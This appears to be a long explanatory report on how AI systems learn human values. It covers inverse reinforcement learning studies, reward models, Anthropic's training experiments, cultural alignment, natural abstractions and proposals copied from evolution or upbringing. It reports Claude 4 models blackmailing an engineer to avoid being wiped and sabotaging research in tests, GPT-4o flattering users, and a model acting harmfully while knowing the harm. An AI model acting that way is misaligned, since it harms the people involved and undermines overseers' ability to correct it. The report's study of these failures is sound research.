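People also may not be equally generous from one task to the next. The researchers cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who behaved differently in a standard trust game when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Participants in the cooking game also received the same payment however many soups they made, so they lost points by helping, but no money.

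The third round raises a different problem because sharing changed during the experiment. Participants whom the program had helped in round 2 shared significantly more in round 3 than they had in round 1, while those it had not helped hardly changed. The gap between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in round 1. An estimate of each group's values based on round 1 would have been out of date two minutes later.

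The help may have changed what people wanted, or they may always have wanted to return favours but had none to return in round 1. The learner could not have distinguished these explanations, because none of its 18 numbers recorded whether the other player had helped before. Its reward functions could include a preference for helping, but not one for helping people who had been kind.

The study is good evidence that IRL can recover a real difference in average behaviour from real people playing an unfamiliar game. It is much weaker evidence about new people, because the researchers trained on the games of all 300 participants and kept none back for testing. The groups also differed in gender. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group, and men shared about 10 per cent more than women. The Latino group was still significantly more helpful in the researchers'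 analysis, but the agents learned from each group's games without adjusting for its mix of men and women.

According to the University of Washington's account of the study, senior author Rajesh Rao expects the approach to scale with more data, which would let a company tune a model to a culture's values before using it there. Oliveira and colleagues add that such a system would learn a group's prejudices as well as its generosity, and they suggest filtering both what it learns from and what it does.

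### How language models learn from preferences

A language model starts as a program trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. At that stage it can continue a kind letter or a threatening one. Developers then show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, to many such choices. The usual assumption is

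P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. This is noisy rationality applied to two options. If A scores 3 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 95 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The scores are the learned values, and the people who compared the answers are the people whose values the system learned.

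The scores can also reward flattery. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that was tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model began to flatter people and encourage bad ideas, which OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company withdrew the update within days.

This training can fail in a new setting in two ways. The reward model may give wrong scores to behaviour unlike anything people compared. The language model may also behave badly in a situation that training didn't cover, even if the reward model would have scored the behaviour correctly.

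### From chatting to acting

Both problems appeared at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary conversations. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models that use tools to act on their own. In one fictional test, a model with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him.

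Kutasov and colleagues came to think that the training had left a gap, rather than accidentally rewarding such behaviour, and that the model filled the gap with what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous machines. In a test of research sabotage, the model behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the learned values seem to have been tied to the Claude character and to have weakened when the model played another.

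The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. The amount of training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
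| Resisting them and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the most surprising, because every example showed an AI refusing to do almost exactly what it was tempted to do in the tests. In the last row, the examples looked nothing like the tests. The user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The user asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer without using any tools.

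The quality of those answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each of them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent. This loosely resembles the usual case for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy, since an AI that learns why an action is good can apply that reason when the action itself no longer fits. The resemblance is only loose because the researchers trained the model on better explanations and did not find a reward function inside it.

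Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built to resemble the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models with broader training. The blackmail result alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

Other kinds of training also helped, without using the tests as training material. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations gave a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were useless for the user's request.

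The reward model did not transfer well either. When the researchers used it to choose training examples, the results were worse than the 15 per cent in the table. They think it was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in these situations. The learned values were probably wrong for the new setting, so training the language model harder to follow them would not have helped.

These results come from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Most of their experiments used the Sonnet and Haiku models, and they say it "remains to be seen" whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. The obvious kind of training generalised badly, and they had to try many others before some generalised better.

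### From one country to another

Learned values also have to carry over to people in other countries, but most language models learn mainly from English text. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with nine countries, including Germany, Iraq and Bangladesh. They chose 62 World Values Survey questions that countries answer differently, and turned each country's most common answer to each question into a statement of its norms.

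They trained some copies of a small language model on sample answers for each country. They trained other copies with rewards from a larger language model, which gave an answer 1 if it supported one of the country's norms, −1 if it contradicted any of them, and 0 otherwise. They then compared the model's answers with the survey, measured its distance from published scores of national culture, and had it try to spot offensive or biased text in the country's language. The table averages the results over the nine countries.

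| Training | Match with survey (higher is better) | Distance from cultural scores (lower is better) | Spotting harmful text (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
| Sample answers, one country per model | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| Rewards from norms, one country per model | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| Sample answers, all countries together | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
| Rewards from norms, all countries together | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

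The survey test is close to the training because the norms came from the same survey, while spotting harmful text is much less like it. When each model was trained on one country, training on sample answers raised the survey score by 3.4 points and the harmful-text score by about 1.5. Training with rewards based on the norms raised both by about 7 points. As in the Claude experiments, teaching a principle carried over to a very different task better than teaching by example.

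Results vary widely between countries, which the averages don't show. For the model trained on all nine countries with rewards from norms, the score for spotting harmful text rose from 34.8 to 61.9 for China but fell from 45.6 to 43.6 for Bangladesh. The learned values are also limited by how well the judge understands each country. Since a country's norm is its most common answer, the training penalises a model for agreeing with a minority view in Turkey or Brazil, and people who hold that view might reasonably say that the system had learned somebody else's values.

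### Knowing people's values and acting on them

Some researchers think language models have largely met the requirement to learn human values. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand them. Some of the best-known systems of the time had learned by playing games against themselves, and nobody could say how such a system would learn human values. Models trained on human writing learn a great deal about values from it. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says the resulting model "understands human values fairly innately now". He had left a job in AI safety because he expected current methods to be enough.

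*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a memo to Anthropic staff, is less cautious about current models than its title suggests. Its author thinks most of them are pretty well aligned, and would find it a close call to choose between the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human.

The usual reply, which Soares also made, is that an AI can know what people value without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, has to know his victims' wants well. In the blackmail test, models that went ahead often wrote first that the plan might count as blackmail, then that their goal mattered more. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in October 2026 that a model could agree an action would be harmful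 and still take it.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* offers an explanation of why knowledge might spread to new settings more easily than good values do. A smart agent corrects its mistaken beliefs about the world when it sees its plans failing, but it does not correct its values in the same way. Suppose a robot wrongly believes that wool survives a hot dryer. If it shrinks Ruth's jumper, it will correct that belief. But a robot that doesn't care about the jumper won't start caring because it shrank.

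Developers can punish bad values in training as well as bad predictions, but they can correct values only in the kinds of situation that people thought to judge. The dryer shrinks wool whether or not anyone is watching, whereas Ruth has to notice a bad choice and judge it before she can correct the robot. For Claude 4, the situations people judged were mostly conversations.

Knowledge and motivation are not completely separate either. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. Teaching a model what it should value changed how it behaved. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks about a question than when asked what "you" think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

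If "learn" in RHollerith's condition means only "form accurate beliefs about", language models have gone a long way towards meeting it for people in general. They have made less progress on particular people, since nobody has written about, for example, how Ruth feels about her wool jumper. The condition is also meant to make the AI's interventions good, and accurate beliefs alone don't ensure that. A test of value learning therefore has to cover what the AI does as well as what it can describe.

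### A test procedure

A builder can start by testing the method on simulated people, because their values are known exactly. The builder writes a simulated person's reward function and planner, shows the learner only the behaviour, and then scores the policy the learner recommends by the true reward function, preferably in an environment the learner has not seen. Predicting a real person's choices is a weaker test, because a learner can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

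The simulated people should include some who break the learner's assumptions by different amounts. For example, the learner built for polite aliens treats each refusal as a sign that a person wants the thing. Suppose a simulated Ruth doesn't want a steam iron, and the builder varies how often she refuses one. If she refuses four offers in ten, the learner gives a tolerable 0.059 probability that she wants it, but if she refuses six in ten, it gives 0.941. The conclusion flips at five in ten, which tells the builder how far human manners can differ from alien ones before the method fails. The builder can then find out how often real people refuse things they don't want.

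A simulation contains only the mistakes its builder thought of, so it is more useful for finding flaws in a method than for showing that the method works. A method that passes still has to be tested with real people.

The builder should test the method on people whose data was kept entirely out of training. Suppose the manufacturer has records of 500 loads from each of 200 households. If it trains on a random 80 per cent of the loads and tests on the rest, nearly every test load will come from a household that is also in the training data. A fairer test sets aside 40 whole households. The robot gets the first 20 loads from each, as it would with a new customer, and has to predict what that household wants for the other 480.

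The method should beat a simple rule such as "do what the average customer wants"; otherwise it has learned nothing about individuals. The builder should check the worst results as well as the average. If the robot is right 95 per cent of the time in 36 households and 15 per cent of the time in the other four, its average is still 87 per cent. Those four may all belong to people like Tomas, who has a false belief about dryers that the model of people leaves out. The builder can look for such cases by holding out every household of one kind.

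Even if none of 40 households suffers a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 households without a failure. Testing more loads from the same 40 households would not help much, because the risk is that the robot misunderstands a kind of person it has not met.

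Anyone who holds out tasks for testing has to decide how new those tasks should be. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a program that learns to recognise forks. Showing it the same forks from other angles tests very little, and a similar fork is only slightly harder. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is very different from the training examples. For Ruth's robot, the equivalents, in the same order, might be next Tuesday's wash, a silk blouse, and packing her suitcase for a funeral.

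The most useful tasks are those where two plausible accounts of Ruth's values lead to different actions. If "Ruth likes dry shirts" and "Ruth likes stiff shirts" lead to the same choice, we can't tell from the robot's success which one it has learned.

On each task, the builder should first ask the robot what Ruth would want and then, in a separate trial, watch what it does.

| | It acts as Ruth would want | It does something else |
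|---|---|---|
| It describes her wishes correctly | Passes | Knows her values but doesn't act on them, so more data about Ruth won't help |
| It describes her wishes wrongly | Lucky, and likely to fail on other tasks | Needs better evidence about Ruth, or a better model of how she behaves |

Held-out tasks stop being a fair test once they influence the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail test after training on similar scenarios, so its success was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. If the builder uses a failure to retrain the robot, the failed task becomes part of the training set and the builder needs a new test task. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later language models may be trained on text that describes it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models whose initial training on text had finished before the blackmail scenario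 became public.

The builder also needs to know whether the tests can catch a bad learner. AI safety researchers deliberately build *model organisms*, which are small models with a known flaw. A laundry company could likewise train one robot to prefer stiff shirts and run its tests on that robot, which would pass only if the tests were too easy.

The last and hardest test combines new people with a new task. For their own study, Oliveira and colleagues propose asking Latino and White participants to play the donation game. If the participants' choices did not match the agents' predictions, the researchers say, the agents would be culturally misaligned, even if they had accurately learned the onion-passing behavior.

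## Judging a method copied from aliens, evolution or upbringing

A builder who invents a learning method knows at least some of its assumptions and can design tests around them, but one who copies a method has to find the assumptions first. Nobody who discussed Hobson's thought experiment named any assumptions that the aliens might have made. The six candidates below, and the alien habits that illustrate them, are original to this report.

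### An audit of the alien design

| What the design might rely on | Invented alien example | Would failure on Earth be obvious? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the builders show approval | Displeased aliens complain at once, so silence means approval | No, because people are silent for many reasons | Compare what the AI infers from silence with what people say when asked later |
| How they err | Each alien makes different mistakes, so the majority is nearly always right | No, because people who share a mistake agree with one another | Correct the mistake for a random half of the people and see whether their inferred values change |
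| That one species built the AI | Nothing else on the planet pursues goals | Yes, to anyone who looks at whose values the AI is learning | Have the AI list them before it acts |
| Which environments they were watched in | Violent seasons change what every action does | No, until someone's surroundings change | Calculate how much the environments differ before watching anyone |
| How long the AI could study before acting | Nobody is building a rival AI | Yes if the AI is still waiting, no if its builders cut the wait short | Test its predictions on new people instead of counting days |
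| Who could correct it | Aliens cannot lie to one another | No, until someone deceives the AI or the AI deceives someone | Rehearse disputes and impersonations while the AI is weak |

Silence can mislead a robot that learned from aliens how to recognise approval. Suppose a pleased alien says nothing on 90 per cent of days and a displeased one on 30 per cent. Each silent day then triples the odds that the robot is doing well. If the robot applies this pattern to Ruth, starts with even odds and she goes away for five days, it will reach odds of 243 to 1 and be 99.6 per cent sure that she likes how it dries her shirts. The right figure is still 50 per cent, because she would have been silent either way. A signal that humans lacked altogether, such as turning blue when pleased, would do less harm, because the robot would keep waiting for it and Ruth would notice the problem within a week.

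Shared mistakes are harder to catch than independent ones. If each alien is wrong about one question in five, independently of the others, a majority of 25 aliens will be wrong only about four times in 10,000. But if 25 people have all read the same false story about dryer fires, asking all of them is no better than asking one. A robot that learned from them would be very confident in the wrong answer, like the learner that misread refusals. To check for this, a builder could show accurate fire statistics to half the households, chosen at random. If those households started using their dryers, the robot had mistaken a false belief for a preference.

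If aliens designed a value-learning method on a planet with no other goal-seeking creatures, they would never have needed code to distinguish their own species from others. On Earth, the same code might also learn the values of chickens, which outnumber people. This mistake could be enormous and still do no harm, because anyone who read the AI's list of whose values it was learning would see the chickens.

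An instruction to watch each person for a year could work well on a planet with violent seasons, but in Singapore, where the weather hardly changes, a year might teach the learner little more than the first month did. The learner would still correctly predict what people did at home, so nothing would look wrong. A builder can catch this in advance without knowing anyone's values, because the angle that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to compare environments depends only on how the environments behave and how much people discount the future.

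If the design needs the AI to observe people for 10,000 days, about 27 years, human builders will notice the wait and want to shorten it. The aliens never did, so their code may not include a warning that the AI isn't ready.

Practice runs of correcting an AI could include two operators who give contradictory orders, or a stranger who uses an operator's password. These tests are good at finding gaps in the rules about who is in charge. They are much weaker evidence about how a more capable AI would behave, because the AI being tested may give way only because it could not win a dispute.

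An audit like this covers only the assumptions its author thought of. The builder could also test the copied learner on dogs, which doesn't require a list of assumptions. Dogs share none of the aliens' history, and their owners know fairly well what the dogs want. A learner that couldn't tell that a dog by the door wants a walk would probably fail with people too. Success would be some evidence that it could learn what people want when they are hungry or uncomfortable, but would show little about whether it could learn values like fairness or ambition.

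### Concepts that different minds might share

The audit should find fewer problems if minds that developed separately use similar concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that a wide variety of minds that learn about the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* notes that this is a strong claim, since it applies to aliens and even alien superintelligences. If it is true, people have a better chance of finding human concepts inside an AI and perhaps of editing its goals.

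*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives two reasons to expect different minds to form some of the same concepts. Every mind is under pressure to save memory, which favours short descriptions that cover many cases. Minds in the same universe also encounter many of the same regularities, such as objects that persist over time. Other regularities are less widely shared, because humans mostly deal with objects about a metre long and events about a second long, and a creature that relied on sonar or smell would form different concepts from one that relied on sight. Alien engineers would therefore probably understand "wet" but might have no concept of "musty". Describing clothes as "smart enough for a funeral" would make sense only to someone who knew a good deal about human customs.

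Wentworth has tried to make the idea precise. According to *The Plan*, he and his collaborators spent most of 2023 and 2024 on *natural latents*. A natural latent of two things is a quantity that you can work out from either thing alone and that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about one thing from the other. For two of Ruth's shirts on the balcony, the afternoon's drying weather is close to a natural latent. It explains why both are dry or both are damp, and you can infer it by touching either shirt.

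This gives a reason to expect two minds to agree. Suppose Ruth's quantity L has the first property and the robot's quantity M has the second. Given L, the shirts are independent, but M can be worked out from either one. This is possible only if M cannot vary once L is known, so L determines M. If both quantities have both properties, each determines the other, and Ruth and the robot have the same concept under different names. The argument assumes that they divide the world into the same parts and agree on the probabilities, so it would not cover an alien that could not tell one shirt from another.

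Shared concepts would help because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues, people's values are about things like shirts and friends, not the quantum fields that make them up. A learner has to find those concepts and connect its own goals to them, not just record how humans use the words.

The hypothesis gives less reason to expect that an alien learner would learn the values themselves. Wentworth's estimate of the probability that the things humans care about are natural abstractions rose from about 70 per cent to at least 85 per cent, but he was less sure that human values are a natural abstraction. An alien learner might recognise jumpers and people on its first day and still not know how Ruth ranks a dry jumper against a low electricity bill. Critics also doubt that concepts which already involve values, such as fairness or dignity, are natural abstractions. Wentworth checks his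 mathematics against ordinary physical systems, which is sensible for concepts like rocks and gases but gives only weak evidence about concepts like fairness.

### The alien zookeeper

A different argument, made on LessWrong, is that an AI needs less knowledge of humans than people fear. The proposer imagines aliens who already understand the biochemistry of life on Earth and want to keep humans in a zoo, and guesses that a guide the length of a single textbook, or perhaps one long chapter, would be enough for most of the humans to survive. Some of the guide would follow from evolution alone, because "don't kill everyone" holds for any species that natural selection produced. A zookeeper who cared about the humans would then want to learn the rest. The proposer estimates that about half of any general library is about how to make humans happy, and developers have already trained language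 models on most of it.

This is a good reply to the claim that human values are too complicated for an AI to learn at all. It is a weaker reply to the worry about copied methods, because the zookeeper needs a way to turn evidence into knowledge as well as a guide. Zookeepers who mistook screaming for singing could follow the guide's chapter on food and temperature perfectly and keep their humans alive but miserable. Survival is also a low standard, since most people would not choose to live in even a well-run zoo.

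The argument also assumes that the zookeeper cares. Its proposer thinks getting an AI to care is the difficult part, since language models learn ambition and competitiveness from human writing as well as kindness. If alien engineers had solved that problem, their solution could be far more useful to humans than their knowledge of how to read behaviour.

### Kindness as an accident of history

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that caring would arise by itself. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. They guess that early hominids predicted friends and rivals by using their own brains as templates, as Yudkowsky thinks people still do. Feeling a little of someone else's pain would then have begun as a by-product of predicting them.

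If that is right, kindness depended on a particular problem and a shortcut for solving it. An AI that predicts people from billions of pages of text doesn't need the shortcut, and aliens might not have taken it either. An alien design might produce a caring AI by copying some feature of alien minds that humans lack, and a human team could copy every line of that design without knowing which part made the AI care.

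The zookeeper example is compatible with the idea that kindness is an accident. Any social species may end up with a few similar rules, while the strength of its sympathy and the range of creatures it covers depend on history. A design that relied only on the shared rules would carry over better than one that relied on the strength and range of the aliens' sympathy. We might not be able to tell from the code and research notes which kind of design we had, because the aliens have only their own history to compare it with.

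### Copying human social instincts

We don't need to wait for aliens to find a working method, because some people already turn out kind and honest. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* suggests working out why we trust some humans, instead of leaving that unexplained and putting those humans in charge of the AI. It quotes the objection that evolved and early-learned behaviour is far from the hard part of alignment, and that nobody proposes having children or chimpanzees supervise AI.

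Steven Byrnes has worked on the suggestion for years. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he asks what programmers should do if someone discovers how the human brain produces intelligence and builds an AI that works the same way. Such an AI would learn from a reward signal that its programmers write. Unlike Ruth's reward function, which describes what she wants, this signal trains the AI. Humans' innate drives, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, play a similar role.

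Byrnes thinks two drives account for much of human decency. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want to be liked and, in time, take pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching. He would leave out two other drives, enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights.

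The two drives have to balance. Sympathy Reward alone would make a superintelligence that maximised pleasure, perhaps by strapping everybody to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward counteracts this because it leads to respect for norms and for what other people want. If Sympathy Reward were extremely weak, it would do nothing. There should be a useful range between these extremes, but Byrnes doesn't know where it lies.

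Human upbringing also involves things that AI training normally lacks. Humans have a body and grow up among other people at human speed. They seem to be born with detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, speech and soft touch and help them learn whose feelings matter. These detectors are imperfect even in people, only some of whom care about flies. An AI with poor detectors might be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could train detectors for faces and speech. They could also choose whose approval the AI seeks, whereas parents can't choose this for a teenager.

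Human beings also grow up among equals. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever catch, so the same instinct might not keep it honest. But Byrnes also points out that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never catch them at anything, and that he himself minds lying even when the listener wouldn't care. He concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

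He sees a danger in the obvious approach of making an AI want a particular person's approval. The AI has to learn what earns approval, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the person reacts to the impression the AI makes. He prefers to give the AI a strong dislike of being confused and let pride in truthfulness grow from that. Even so, he calls his favourite plan the least bad one and expects it to fail. He also assumes other groups could build similar AI within a year or two at most. The AI might learn much faster than a child, but people would still give their approval at human speed.

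### What billions of people show about alignment

*Shard theory* offers a more hopeful case for learning from human upbringing. It treats values as strategies that earned reward in particular circumstances and then became self-sustaining. Its supporters argue that alignment researchers neglect their best evidence, the billions of humans who are general learners and have already acquired values. One supporter supposes, for the sake of argument, that 300 million people would destroy the world if they had unlimited power. Over 95 per cent of people still would not, and the supporter argues that an alignment method with that success rate over billions of trials would be promising.

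Upbringing has never been tested with unlimited power. Autocrats are the nearest cases, and their rule tends to get worse over the decades. Power may attract unusually ruthless people, though, so autocrats are poor evidence about everyone else. Critics note that people who would never wipe out humanity still cut down forests for things they want more. A one in twenty chance of turning out badly is also more dangerous in a single superintelligence than in each of many people, because there may be no others to restrain the superintelligence.

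Supporters reply that an AI need not learn like a typical animal, because developers train it on data from humans. This reply is stronger than it was in 2022, when critics could still contrast human artists with image generators that took no pride in their work. Developers can now study misbehaviour in capable AI systems directly, as Kutasov and colleagues did with Claude, so humans are no longer the only evidence about how general learners acquire values.

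### Running evolution again

Copying upbringing assumes a human brain to start with. In *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, Kwa (2022) asks whether researchers could simulate the evolution that produced that brain. The result would be a new superintelligent species with values somewhat like ours. Kwa gave the idea less than a 20 per cent chance of being good.

Researchers would first decide which features of human evolution mattered for values. For example, humans may have become caring because they form couples, or because they can learn what others think by asking them. The researchers would then build as many of these features as they could into a training process that was otherwise much more efficient than evolution. In the last few generations, they might select for cooperation and concern for others, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs.

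The plan needs human values to be robust to small changes in the process that produced them. Removing one human value, such as the love of novelty, might ruin the future, but Kwa hopes that a small change to the process would do less damage. Kwa thinks it quite possible that fewer than 100 features would be enough to get half the value of humanity's extrapolated volition. If 100 features were all essential, a simulation with a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right. The plan fails if values depend on countless incidental steps that nobody can identify.

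Ordinary AI training has no generations of creatures that depend on one another, and adding them would take much more computing. Kwa thinks developers might accept a plan that needed three times as much computing as its rivals, but probably not a thousand times as much. There is also no obvious way to test the result. Ruth can tell a builder whether her shirts are right, but a builder faced with a new species would have to judge whether its values were half as good as humanity's, perhaps before it had done anything important.

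Current language models achieve part of what both plans aim for, and do so more easily, because they learn from the writing of people already shaped by evolution and upbringing. But a model can know what those people cared about without acting on it, as the blackmail tests showed.

### Bostrom's Hail Mary

All these methods copy some way of acquiring values. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes copying the resulting values instead. If nobody can work out in time how to program coherent extrapolated volition, Bostrom suggests making the AI follow the lead of alien superintelligences that may exist elsewhere. Some of them might have values close enough to ours for the outcome to be far better than a universe full of paperclips.

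The first version would have the AI build whatever it thinks alien superintelligences build. The AI would have to guess, so it would need a way to measure how close a guess is. By a crude physical measure, a large man is more like a cylinder of his own size and mass than like a small man, though any human would say the opposite. Programmers would also have to define space, time and matter in code.

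In the second version, the AI does what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if they were asked. It works out what they would say without contacting them. This avoids the measure of similarity and uses the aliens' greater skill at specifying values. One alien might reply with a program that finds out what humans would want, but another might reply with a program that serves the alien instead. The designers would also have to write code that finds superintelligent agents within the AI's picture of the world, asks them a hypothetical question and reads the answer.

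Combining many aliens' answers could dilute bad ones, but it would reward an alien AI for copying itself to get more votes. Bostrom suggests counting only superintelligences that arose independently, but an alien AI would then have a reason to stop others from arising.

His main proposal relies on *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Programmers would make their AI want every alien superintelligence to build a "cookie", a small and otherwise worthless object such as a particular data file. Aliens who predicted this could build one cheaply and gain some influence over what the AI does on Earth. Leaving out a tiny extra term, Bostrom's formula for the AI's goals, when U₁ is not negative, is

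U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ is its main goal, U₂ is the share of alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

Suppose the AI's main goal has gone wrong and it wants paperclips, which it can make from 100 billion galaxies. If γ is 0.1, persuading another 1 per cent of alien AIs to build cookies multiplies U by 1.001. The AI would therefore give up about 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, or 100 million. Bostrom's paper gives a billion, apparently a slip. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of the gain, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get 1 per cent of the weight. That leaves humans 100 galaxies, or a thousand by his figure. Either would be vast for a civilisation with one planet, but the percentages are only illustrations.

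The cookie has to be easy for a superintelligence to guess and hard for a civilisation like ours to find by chance. Bostrom considers using the human genome, so that only aliens with ancestors like ours would know the recipe, but shows that this fails. In a small universe, nobody else has our genome. If the universe is big enough to contain our genome twice, so many species will have built AIs that want different genomes that aliens could build almost any genome and find a trading partner. Also, if too many aliens trade with one AI, each one's share of influence may be worth no more than the cookie. And if other AIs' trades would produce the cookies anyway, ours has no reason to trade for them.

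The Hail Mary avoids most of the audit because the AI doesn't need to interpret silence or refusals from anyone on Earth. It relies instead on assumptions about beings nobody can observe. A builder can test a copied learner on 40 new households and count its mistakes, but cannot check whether an AI is right about what distant superintelligences want. Bostrom presents the idea as a fallback, and it seems to be no more than that.

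### How human-like an AI's motives have to be

Most of these proposals try to produce an AI that cares about what humans care about. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that many useful AIs don't need to meet this standard. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs trained by current methods may have strange motives, and that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of almost no value to humans. That rules out a "sovereign" AI, which nobody could correct, but not one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

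For that kind of AI, the most important motives apply to actions rather than outcomes. An AI that won't lie checks whether a statement it is about to make is a lie. It doesn't try to minimise lies in the world, so it won't take control of the world's communications to prevent them. Its idea of lying may differ from a human's in odd cases, as long as it behaves safely in the cases it meets. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make and can still be reliable enough to use.

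He also thinks AI training has an advantage over evolution. Natural selection couldn't give humans the goal of spreading their genes, because for most of history they had no concept of genes. Language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so training can use those concepts to shape their motives.

Carlsmith warns that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to turn down power. An AI told to achieve something over many years will also push against every rule that slows it down, and may find a harmful way to reach its goal that no rule forbids.

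A copied design's prohibitions would therefore need checking even if the AI's only job were to follow instructions. The aliens' rules might not forbid bribery, for the same reason they might not forbid flattery, so an AI that obeyed them all could get a building permit by bribing the official who grants it.
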